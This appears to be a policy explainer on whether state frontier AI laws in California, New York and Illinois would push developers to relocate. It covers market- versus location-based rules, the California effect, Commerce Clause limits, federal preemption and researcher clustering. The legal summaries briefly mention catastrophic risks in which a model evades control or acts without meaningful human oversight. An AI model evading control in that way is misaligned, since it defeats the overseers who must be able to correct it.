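# Would State AI Rules Drive Frontier Developers Elsewhere?

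## What does it mean to say that state rules would drive AI developers away?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all based in or near San Francisco. State laws on frontier AI usually identify these companies by their revenue and how much computing they use in training. California, New York and Illinois have the strongest such laws, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a 2026 press release from the legislators behind those laws, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opponents of state regulation often predict that developers will respond by leaving.

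That prediction drew wide attention in 2024, during the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047. Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill that February, both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Their developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

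A model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. This takes a cluster of specialised chips with fast connections between them. The smallest cluster that SB 1047 regulated, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the bill's training threshold. Actual training would take longer because clusters run well below their maximum. Legislative staff estimated in June 2024 that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any existing model (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

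After training a model, a developer can keep the weights on machines it controls and let people use the model through an app or a paid connection, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Either way, the executives, the researchers, the chips, the company's legal home and its customers can all be in different states, so "leaving" a state can mean several different things.

### The dispute over SB 1047

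On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. In the letter OpenAI (2024) argued mostly that frontier models raise national security questions, which belong to the federal government. It warned about departures in one sentence, writing that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state in search of greater opportunity". Kwon also endorsed an earlier warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose. In her letter for the House Science Committee (2024), Lofgren wrote that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

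Kwon's sentence was about people looking for better prospects, and Kwon did not write that OpenAI itself would move. Fortune (2024) nonetheless reported the letter as suggesting that companies would leave California to avoid the bill's requirements.

Wiener had already answered Lofgren ten days before OpenAI wrote. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) said that opponents had predicted departures before, for instance over the state's data privacy law, and had always been wrong. He gave no figures to support this. His stronger argument was the legal one that the bill's duties attached to doing business in California, so a developer that trained its model in another state would still have to meet them unless it gave up the California market. After OpenAI's letter, he dismissed the idea of companies fleeing as a "tired argument", Fortune reported.

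The legal argument greatly weakens the warning. A company that moved to Austin and kept its Californian customers would pay for the move and still have to comply. Even the claim about engineers is weaker, since an engineer who left for a competitor in another state would probably find it had the same duties. In *The California Approach*, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank, promised that states like Texas would welcome the companies that SB 1047 drove out, but Texas could not exempt them from the bill.

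Wiener's account goes a little further than the bill's wording. The California Legislature defined a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, and the definition doesn't mention being located or doing business in California. Whether the bill applied to a company outside the state would have depended on general limits to a state's power, which no court had to work out because the bill was vetoed.

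Wiener's reply does not address another version of the warning, that a company might leave because it dislikes the direction of a state's politics or expects harsher rules next year, even if moving gives it no relief from the current ones. Paul Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association, and Simon Last, a co-founder of the San Francisco software company Notion, debated the exit claim in paired opinion pieces for the *Los Angeles Times*. Lekas wrote that companies would have to weigh "near-impossible standards" against the value of doing business elsewhere. Last called the exit claim "nonsensical" because California would keep the talent and capital that attract companies. Neither man offered data or spoke for a frontier developer.

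Frontier developers disagreed about the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the company's amendments (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). It is also unclear how much a company would have escaped by leaving. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, pointed out that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under tort law, which is long established and widespread. On their reading, the bill mostly spelled out how to meet that duty, though it would also have widened the state's power to act against a developer that refused to test its models.

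Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with developers leaving California. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation but did not predict that any company would leave, and he accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Whatever lobbyists told him in private, his veto message is poor evidence that the warning about developers leaving was correct, or even that it persuaded him.

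### The Encina forecast

The most definite prediction came from the consultancy Encina Advisors. Its *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a six-page slide document dated 12 August, concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would shut down or move out of state if the bill passed. Encina did not survey companies, model their costs or estimate how many would leave. It conceded that the loss was hard to quantify because the industry was so young.

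Encina counted the jobs, wages and state income tax that California already had in 2023: 111,259 jobs, $24.0 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in tax. These totals cover the whole statistical category of research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. Encina put OpenAI and Anthropic in that category, but a laboratory that develops new alloys would belong there too. The category had 3,496 establishments in California, while only a handful of companies anywhere could spend $100 million on a training run.

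In the same document, Encina described a rise in the state's capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 percent increase, but the increase is 132 percent. It also cited a *Forbes* list on which 32 of the 50 most promising privately held AI companies were Californian. That list excludes public companies such as Google and Meta. In his veto message, Newsom called California home to "32 of the world's 50 leading" AI companies, which looks like the same count without the "privately held" qualifier.

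Encina's argument that the bill could lead developers to leave rests on uncertainty about liability. For start-ups, Encina took its account of that uncertainty from a question-and-answer page by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. It then suggested that relocation within the United States could be attractive, since other states had technology centres and moving there would cost less than moving overseas. It did not consider whether a company in one of those states would still have to comply with the bill, although Wiener had raised this point in writing the day before. Fear of liability might persuade a company to stop building large models, but it gives the company no particular reason to build them in another state, such as Texas.

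The bill also changed after Encina had finished. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists further amendments on 19 and 22 August. The version before the Assembly committee in June required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harms, while the final text required "reasonable care". By the final vote, the legislature had also removed the criminal penalties for perjury. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, had called the threat of perjury charges a surefire way to make developers flee.

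Neither Encina nor the California Chamber of Commerce disclosed who paid for the 2024 study, but the Chamber or an affiliate most likely commissioned it. The study is on a Chamber website, and its forecast was the main item in CalChamber's alert *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, which repeats the 32 percent slip and names the Chamber as leader of the business coalition against the bill. The same website carries Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025), which does estimate what a bill on automated employment decisions would cost employers, starting at $523.7 million a year. A sponsored forecast can still be right, but the 2024 study gives no estimate of departures that anyone could check, which is a bigger problem than who paid for it.

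### Six things that "leaving" can mean

Much of the argument over SB 1047 ran together events that have different causes and do different things to a state.

The most visible way for a company to leave is to move its headquarters, so that its top executives and official main office are in another state. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021 but still builds cars in Fremont, California. *California's Anchor Firms Are Hiring. Just Not in California*, a 2026 commentary against a proposed wealth tax, gives two similar examples: Oracle, which still has a large campus in the Bay Area, and Charles Schwab, which still has a significant presence in San Francisco.

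Moving researchers is more serious for an AI developer, because every new model depends on their skill. A company might transfer a training team from San Francisco to Seattle. Researchers might also leave on their own to join a rival or found a start-up, which is closer to what Kwon warned about.

A developer can move its training compute to another state without moving its staff. Engineers in San Francisco, for example, can train a model on a cluster rented in Texas. California then loses a data centre, along with its construction work and property tax, but keeps the laboratory.

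Every corporation also has a legal home, the state under whose law it exists. Changing that state is called redomiciling, and it doesn't move any of the work. Tesla redomiciled from Delaware to Texas in 2024, well after it had moved its headquarters there. Taken literally, Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate in other jurisdictions refers to redomiciling. This is the least alarming kind of move, because many companies that do most of their work in California are already Delaware corporations.

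In a market withdrawal, the developer stays where it is but stops offering a product to people in the place that made the rules. Of the responses covered so far, only this one would have ended a developer's duties under SB 1047 as Wiener described them. Lofgren gave the example of Meta, which had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models (models that handle images and sound as well as text) in Europe. Meta's decision shows that developers sometimes carry out such threats, even in a very large market, but Meta withheld only one line of models and kept running its other services in Europe.

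In the sixth outcome, new operations open outside California but existing ones stay. A company keeps its California offices and puts its next laboratory in another state, or a founder who would once have come to San Francisco starts up somewhere else. According to the wealth-tax commentary, California has missed out on up to a quarter of a million jobs that established firms created elsewhere. That figure is an advocate's upper bound and covers firms in general rather than AI developers. Some of those jobs would also have gone to other states under any policy. Still, this kind of loss is easy to overlook because companies rarely announce a decision not to open an office.

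Counting departures is not enough to judge whether a state rule has driven developers away. The count would include a headquarters move that made national news, even if nearly all the research stayed. It would leave out a gradual shift in hiring to other states, which can harm a state far more over ten years even if no company leaves.

The design of a rule affects whether a developer can escape it by moving. On Wiener's reading, SB 1047 was a market-based rule, which applied because a developer offered its product in the state. A location-based rule applies because the work takes place there, so a company can escape it by moving the work. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on fiscal questions, reviewed a proposed ballot initiative of this second type. The initiative would give a new state commission power over "frontier AI companies",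 defined as only those that conduct substantial AI research and development in California. A developer could avoid the commission's power by moving its laboratories out of the state, and still sell to Californians. The analysts wrote that companies could change their research, development or investment decisions in response, which would affect tax revenue if it changed profits or employment in the state. They added that whether this would occur "is uncertain".

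## Can a developer escape a state's AI law by moving?

A county permit for a data centre is location-based because it applies to a particular site. A developer that dislikes the conditions can build in another state and keep all its customers. A limit on the emissions of cars sold in a state is market-based, because a carmaker has to meet it wherever its factory is. A legislature can also write a law that applies to developers that either work or sell in the state, and a developer would then have to move its work and withdraw its product to escape it.

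The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers mainly through their products, so moving a laboratory to Texas would change very little for a company that kept selling in those three states. Some of the laws are clearer about this than others, though, and California's barely addresses it.

### What the three laws require

Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 was the country's first frontier AI safety law and a milder successor to the vetoed bill, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a renegotiated version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.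 Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Its legislature had passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

New York and Illinois reused most of California's wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That count includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same two thresholds.

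Most of the duties concern disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

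With each new model, a frontier developer must publish a short report on its intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments. Frontier developers must also tell a state agency about critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. Large developers regularly send the agency a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

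None of the three laws requires a developer to get the state's approval before it trains or releases a model. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the amended act has no such ban. New York and Illinois still forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists little more than the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts.

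| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
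| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Stated link to the state | None | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York | In the filing duty only |

These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, though smaller ones have some of the same duties. Only a state's attorney general can sue to collect them. But California lets employees sue a developer for retaliating against them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York and Illinois can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing.

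The audit is Illinois's main addition, and Levi and colleagues note that no other state requires one. The auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor sees the unredacted safety documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The filing and whistleblower duties start in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act gives no later date for release reports or incident reports, so those duties probably start in 2027 too.

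### What ties a developer to each state

SB 53 has no clause limiting it to developers with a link to California. The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power a company used, and a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, who could be anywhere. Read literally, the law would make a frontier developer in Texas with no customers, staff or computers in California report its incidents to California's government.

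A court would be unlikely to go that far, partly because California's courts generally presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct outside the state. A Texas company with customers in California is a harder case. Selling to them would almost certainly subject the company to the duties that come with releasing a model. It is less clear whether the company would have to send California a risk assessment for a model that only its own staff in Texas used.

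New York's amended act is more explicit, applying only to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Any one of those links is enough, so a developer would have to stop serving New Yorkers as well as move its researchers out of the state to escape the act. In practice the customers matter most, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the act as covering developers who make their models available in the state.

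The act does not define "developed" or "operating", so its reach is unclear in some cases. One engineer working from an apartment in Brooklyn might be enough to count as developing a model partly in New York. A developer that publishes a model's weights might be unable to withdraw it from the state, since anyone with a copy could run it on a server in Buffalo. But a model that a company trains and uses entirely outside New York seems to fall outside the act, even if the company sells other models in the state.

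Illinois's law is somewhere in between. Its filing duty applies to a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a model "in whole or in part in this State", but its sections on frameworks, audits and incidents do not mention any link to Illinois. A court could apply that wording to the whole act, or let the other duties reach as far as the Constitution allows.

Companies that sell their models nationwide have little to gain from these ambiguities, since they already offer them in all three states. To escape the laws, such a company would at least have to stop offering its models there and move any remaining development or servers out of New York and Illinois.

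### Which exit would escape which rule

The next state law may differ from these three, so the table shows how a developer could escape the main types of rule that states have considered or might consider, assuming legislatures draft them in the usual way.

| Type of rule | What usually triggers it | What a developer would have to do to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Offering a model in the state | Withdraw from the market |
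| Incident reporting | Offering or running a model in the state | Withdraw from the market and move any servers running the model |
| Whistleblower protection | Employing people in the state | Relocate the protected staff |
| Liability for harm | Causing an injury in the state | No complete escape; market withdrawal reduces the risk |
| Release approval | Offering a model in the state | Withdraw from the market |
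| Limits on training | Training in the state, or selling a model trained in a prohibited way | Relocate training compute in the first case; withdraw from the market in the second |
| Data-centre permits | Building on a site in the state | Build elsewhere |

A developer would not escape any of these rules just by moving its headquarters or reincorporating in another state, because the rules usually don't depend on where a company is based or incorporated.

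Liability is the hardest part of a state's law to escape by moving, because a model can cause harm in a place where its developer does no business. If someone in Nevada used a model to attack a hospital's computers in Los Angeles, the hospital would probably try to sue in California under California law. The developer might argue that California's courts have no power over it, but the outcome would depend on the facts, and having no Californian customers might not be enough to defeat the claim.

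Whether a developer can escape a state's limit on training by moving depends on what triggers the limit. If a state caps the size of training runs inside its borders, a developer can avoid the cap by renting a cluster in another state. If the state instead bans the sale of any model whose training exceeded the cap, the ban applies wherever the model was trained. A legislature worried about losing laboratories would therefore do better with the sales ban, although it is more open to a constitutional challenge.

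### The California effect

When companies can avoid a state's rule only by leaving its market, many prefer to comply, and some then follow the strict state's rule everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in the 1990s, after the influence of California's car emissions standards. Anu Bradford, a law professor, later used a similar idea to explain the worldwide influence of European Union rules. She argues that five conditions must hold for a rule to spread this way.

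The first condition is a market large enough that leaving it would cost more than complying. California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the US population, and few companies selling a general-purpose product would readily give up a market that size.

The state also needs regulatory capacity, meaning penalties that companies take seriously and the expertise to apply its rules. The three laws are probably weakest here. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer. New York is at least setting up a dedicated office, which the developers will pay for, while California assigned its Office of Emergency Services to receive reports.

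The third condition is that the standard be strict, and the existing laws only partly meet it. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though it found their reporting uneven. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that the ones that became law mirrored industry practice. So a developer that publishes a framework for the whole country would have done some of that without California's law.

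Bradford's fourth condition is an inelastic target, which means that whatever the state regulates cannot easily move away. Consumers are inelastic because they won't move to another state to use a different chatbot, but training clusters are much more elastic. This condition restates in economic terms the distinction between market-based and location-based rules.

Finally, the product or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that running a separate version for each place is impossible or too expensive. A safety framework on a public website is non-divisible because people in every state can read it. Training is also hard to divide, because a company would not want to pay for a second frontier model for one state. But access is easy to divide, as Meta showed in Europe, and a developer could try to block users in one state. Incident reports are divisible too, because a company can send one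 to California without sending one to Texas.

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. It compares this to the EU's data protection law, which global companies chose to follow worldwide rather than run separate systems. This seems right for disclosure rules but is less certain for more burdensome ones. If a state required a long wait for approval before release, for example, a developer might launch in other states first.

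Some opponents of state regulation also expect one state's rules to take effect nationwide, and they object to this. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told the magazine Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the de facto national standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute complained in the same article that a state's rules stop being an experiment "once the fumes escape the hood". This objection is hard to reconcile with the warning that developers will leave. If California's rule applies in practice across the country, a company gains almost nothing by moving to Texas. An opponent could still hold the two views about different rules, or expect some founders to leave out of frustration.

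In 2022, before any of these laws existed, Josephson estimated the chance that Californian AI rules would produce a California effect. He put it at about 80 percent for two kinds of rule and about 20 percent for rules based on computing power. The low figure makes sense for a rule that restricts computing itself, because developers can move their computing out of the state. A limit on machines in California would not affect a model trained in Texas.

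By contrast, SB 53 uses a computing threshold of 10^26 operations only to determine which developers it covers, and it requires those developers to publish and report information. A developer cannot get under the threshold by training in another state; it would have to train a smaller model. SB 53 is therefore a poor test of a forecast about limits on computing.

Twenty percent now looks too low as a forecast about any rule with a compute threshold. New York and Illinois have adopted California's threshold, and large developers must publish their frameworks, which people in every state can read. But the California effect means companies following a state's rule in places that have not adopted it, which is not quite the same as two legislatures copying a third. The major developers also had frameworks before SB 53, so it is hard to say how much of their present behaviour counts as an example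 of the effect.

### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that this also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states. A court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

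The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens and from those pigs' offspring. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to make most of the changes. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected that rule, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' case by five votes to four. The justices disagreed about how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, but most of them left that test available for future cases.

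*Ross* helps the states considerably. If California can set conditions on how an Iowa farmer houses pigs whose meat is sold in California, it can probably require a Texas developer to publish a safety document for a model sold to Californians.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thinks some state proposals still go too far. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, it accepts that states can set standards for people and businesses inside their borders, but objects that several proposals would affect model developers far outside them. It adds that some lawmakers have justified their proposals by pointing to the absence of a federal law. That could hurt a state in court, because a legislature that tries to fill a national gap has more trouble showing that the benefits are local. The firm also quotes the Supreme Court on the danger of "economic Balkanization", in which states break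 up the national market with conflicting rules. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Frazier similarly warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could hold back AI development for everyone.

California can reply that *Ross* requires more than effects in other states. SB 53 treats a laboratory in Austin the same as one in San Francisco. Its costs also fall largely on Californian companies, which can lobby the legislature that passed it, whereas Iowa's pig farmers had no vote in California. Publishing documents is also a fairly light burden compared with rebuilding barns.

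For the three existing laws, the reply is more convincing than the objection, at least when a developer sells in the state. Andreessen Horowitz would have a better case against a law that dictated how to train a model, particularly if two states made incompatible demands. Its case would also be better against a literal reading of SB 53, under which California could regulate a company with no connection to the state. New York's scope clause avoids that problem, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the narrower scope may help the act survive a legal challenge.

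A developer that persuaded a court to strike down SB 53 would also have one less reason to relocate, because it would be free of the law without moving.

### Similar laws and federal preemption

Each state that passes a similar law leaves a developer one less place to go. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national compliance standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states and nationwide. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called it a kind of reverse federalism. From 2027, a company serving all three states will have to be ready to report an incident within 72 hours, even if all its offices are in California, where the usual deadline is 15 days.

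A federal law could change the choice of destinations more abruptly, because Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, including SB 53. If Congress replaced the state rules with one national rule, a developer would face the same duties in every state and would have to leave the country, or at least the American market, to find different ones. If Congress instead blocked the state rules without replacing them, a developer would have no state rules to avoid by moving.

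President Trump has pushed for preemption since November 2025, when he called for one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". A month later he issued an executive order with that aim, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF, 2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state statute. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since then, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That is a little too strong as a general rule, since an agency can sometimes override state law using power that Congress has given it.

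Congress has not passed a preemption law either. Two attempts had failed by the time the White House released its policy framework in March 2026, according to Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall.

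Obernolte and Trahan then backed the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Its sponsors promised uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

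By 4 December 2026, the federal proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. If one passed, the federal rules would be the minimum in every state, and a developer could gain by leaving a state only if that state had a stricter, location-based rule.

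The executive branch is already narrowing the differences between states. Hashim and colleagues say that one bill, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A company that moved from Chicago to Austin to avoid Illinois's audits would therefore face a federal deadline a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

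## Which parts of frontier AI development can move, and where to?

A frontier developer can change its legal home with a vote and some paperwork, and it can put its next data centre in almost any state with enough electricity. Its investors would probably follow it. Its researchers are much harder to move because they can quit. Those in San Francisco have several rival developers nearby that would hire them.

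A state that restricted training within its borders would mostly lose future data centres, and California has few large ones. Restricting research there would put more pressure on the state's laboratories, which could avoid the rules only by moving their staff out of state.

### Researchers

The Bay Area has more AI workers than any other part of North America, but most AI workers live elsewhere. The property firm CBRE counted 98,699 people with AI skills there in June 2026, about 13 percent of the 751,000 in the United States and Canada (*Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback*, 2026). The New York area had 67,949, Seattle had 41,591 and Washington, D.C., had 33,515.

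That share seems to be falling. CBRE's count for the Bay Area in 2025 was 76,079, according to Connect CRE's *AI-Related Tech Talent Grows 24% in Bay Area*, so the number rose by 30 percent in a year. The count across the two countries rose by 45 percent, which implies that the Bay Area had nearly 15 percent of the total a year earlier. But this is weak evidence about frontier developers, because CBRE's figures cover technology workers in all industries. A programmer who builds a fraud detector for a bank counts as much as a researcher who trains models at OpenAI. New York, which ranks second, also has its own frontier AI law.

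A count of all technology jobs would be even more misleading. In CBRE's latest survey, New York passed the Bay Area for the first time, with 394,300 technology jobs to 375,730 (The Next Web, *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco*). The Bay Area had lost 23,900 technology jobs since 2022 while quickly adding AI jobs.

Data on where the developers' own staff work are poor. The software vendor Unify estimates that OpenAI has about 1,767 employees in San Francisco, 244 in New York, 108 in Seattle and 92 in London. The estimate is undated and OpenAI has probably grown since, so the proportions are more useful than the totals. San Francisco has roughly two thirds of the staff that Unify lists.

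Job advertisements suggest that core research is concentrated in a few cities. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* advertises a post in San Francisco on the team that trains the company's agents. Anthropic's *Join our team* offers research posts in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, and fellowships that people can also take up in London or Ontario. Anthropic is therefore already hiring researchers in Washington, a state without a frontier AI law, and could expand there without closing anything in California.

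Much of the developers' hiring isn't for research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent, and nearly half of the sales roles were outside the United States. Open roles are not the same as existing staff, but they show why a new office in another state or country may have nothing to do with regulation, since a company needs salespeople near its customers.

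Office leases show the same concentration in San Francisco. AI companies leased 2.5 million square feet in the city in 2025 and occupied about 12 percent of its filled office space by December, according to The Real Deal's *AI boom fuels San Francisco's latest office leasing achievement* (2025). Since 2019 they have leased nearly 11 million square feet there, CBRE reports, compared with 4 million in Manhattan and 1.7 million in Seattle. Including Silicon Valley, the total is roughly 21 million, according to CBRE's *AI Boom Drives Office Leasing Surge in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A company can leave before its lease ends, but it may have to keep paying rent on the empty space. About a third of San Francisco's offices were vacant at the end of 2025, so it could be hard to find another tenant for a large lease.

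### Why researchers cluster

Companies accept San Francisco's high rents and wages partly because of agglomeration, the productivity that people and firms gain from being near others in the same field. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti measured this gain by tracking the patents of 109,846 American inventors over several decades. He compared how many patents each inventor produced when the local cluster, meaning the inventors in the same field and city, was larger or smaller. Following the same people over time let him separate the effect of a big cluster from the tendency of talented people to live in one.

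The ten largest computer science clusters had 69 percent of the country's inventors in that field. Moretti estimated that an inventor produces about 0.07 percent more patents when the cluster is 1 percent larger. At that rate, an inventor would produce about 17 percent more in a cluster ten times as large.

He also studied Rochester, New York, where the decline of the film company Kodak after 1996 cut the local cluster by about half. Inventors there who worked outside Kodak and photography became about a fifth less productive than inventors in other cities. This loss is much larger than his main estimate implies, perhaps because the decline of a city's dominant employer hurts other inventors in several ways.

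Dallas has about 30 percent as many AI-skilled workers as the Bay Area. If Moretti's main estimate applied to these workers, a researcher who moved from San Francisco to Dallas would become about 8 percent less productive. A move to Seattle would reduce productivity by about 6 percent, and a move to New York by 2 or 3 percent.

These rough illustrations could be wrong in either direction. Frontier research is more concentrated than AI work in general, so the real gap between San Francisco and Dallas is probably wider than in CBRE's numbers. AI researchers also produce a lot that is never patented. But a developer that moved hundreds of researchers together would take part of the cluster with it. An 8 percent loss would hurt a company racing its rivals, but it would not rule out a move.

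### How researchers respond to taxes

Moretti and Daniel Wilson, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017) that taxes affect where scientists live, so agglomeration is not the only influence. They used patent records from 1976 to 2010 to trace the home states of "star" scientists, those in the top 5 percent by number of patents. For each pair of states, they measured whether the flow of stars from one to the other changed when the difference in taxes changed. This controls for fixed advantages such as California's climate and universities.

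When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 percent relative to another, the flow of stars towards it eventually rose by about 1.8 percent. For corporate income tax, the figure was 1.9 percent. Few stars move in any one year, so the number living in the state rose by about 0.4 percent a year.

Moretti and Wilson estimate that New York brought in about three more star scientists a year by cutting its top income tax rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006. Over ten years that would be 30 people, or 2.6 percent of the state's stars, a slow gain but one a state might care about.

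Moretti and Wilson found that corporate taxes affected scientists' migration only in states where a company's tax bill depended partly on its payroll there. They found no effect in states that tax a company according to its share of sales in the state. A company in such a state could not lower its bill by moving its scientists, just as a developer cannot escape a market-based AI rule by moving its researchers.

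California's history is also a reason not to expect a sudden exodus. In 2010, state income tax took about 8.1 percent of a top earner's income in California and nothing in Texas or Washington. Moretti and Wilson found little relationship between a state's tax level and its number of star scientists, because other differences between states mattered much more. Their result is about people who were already close to moving.

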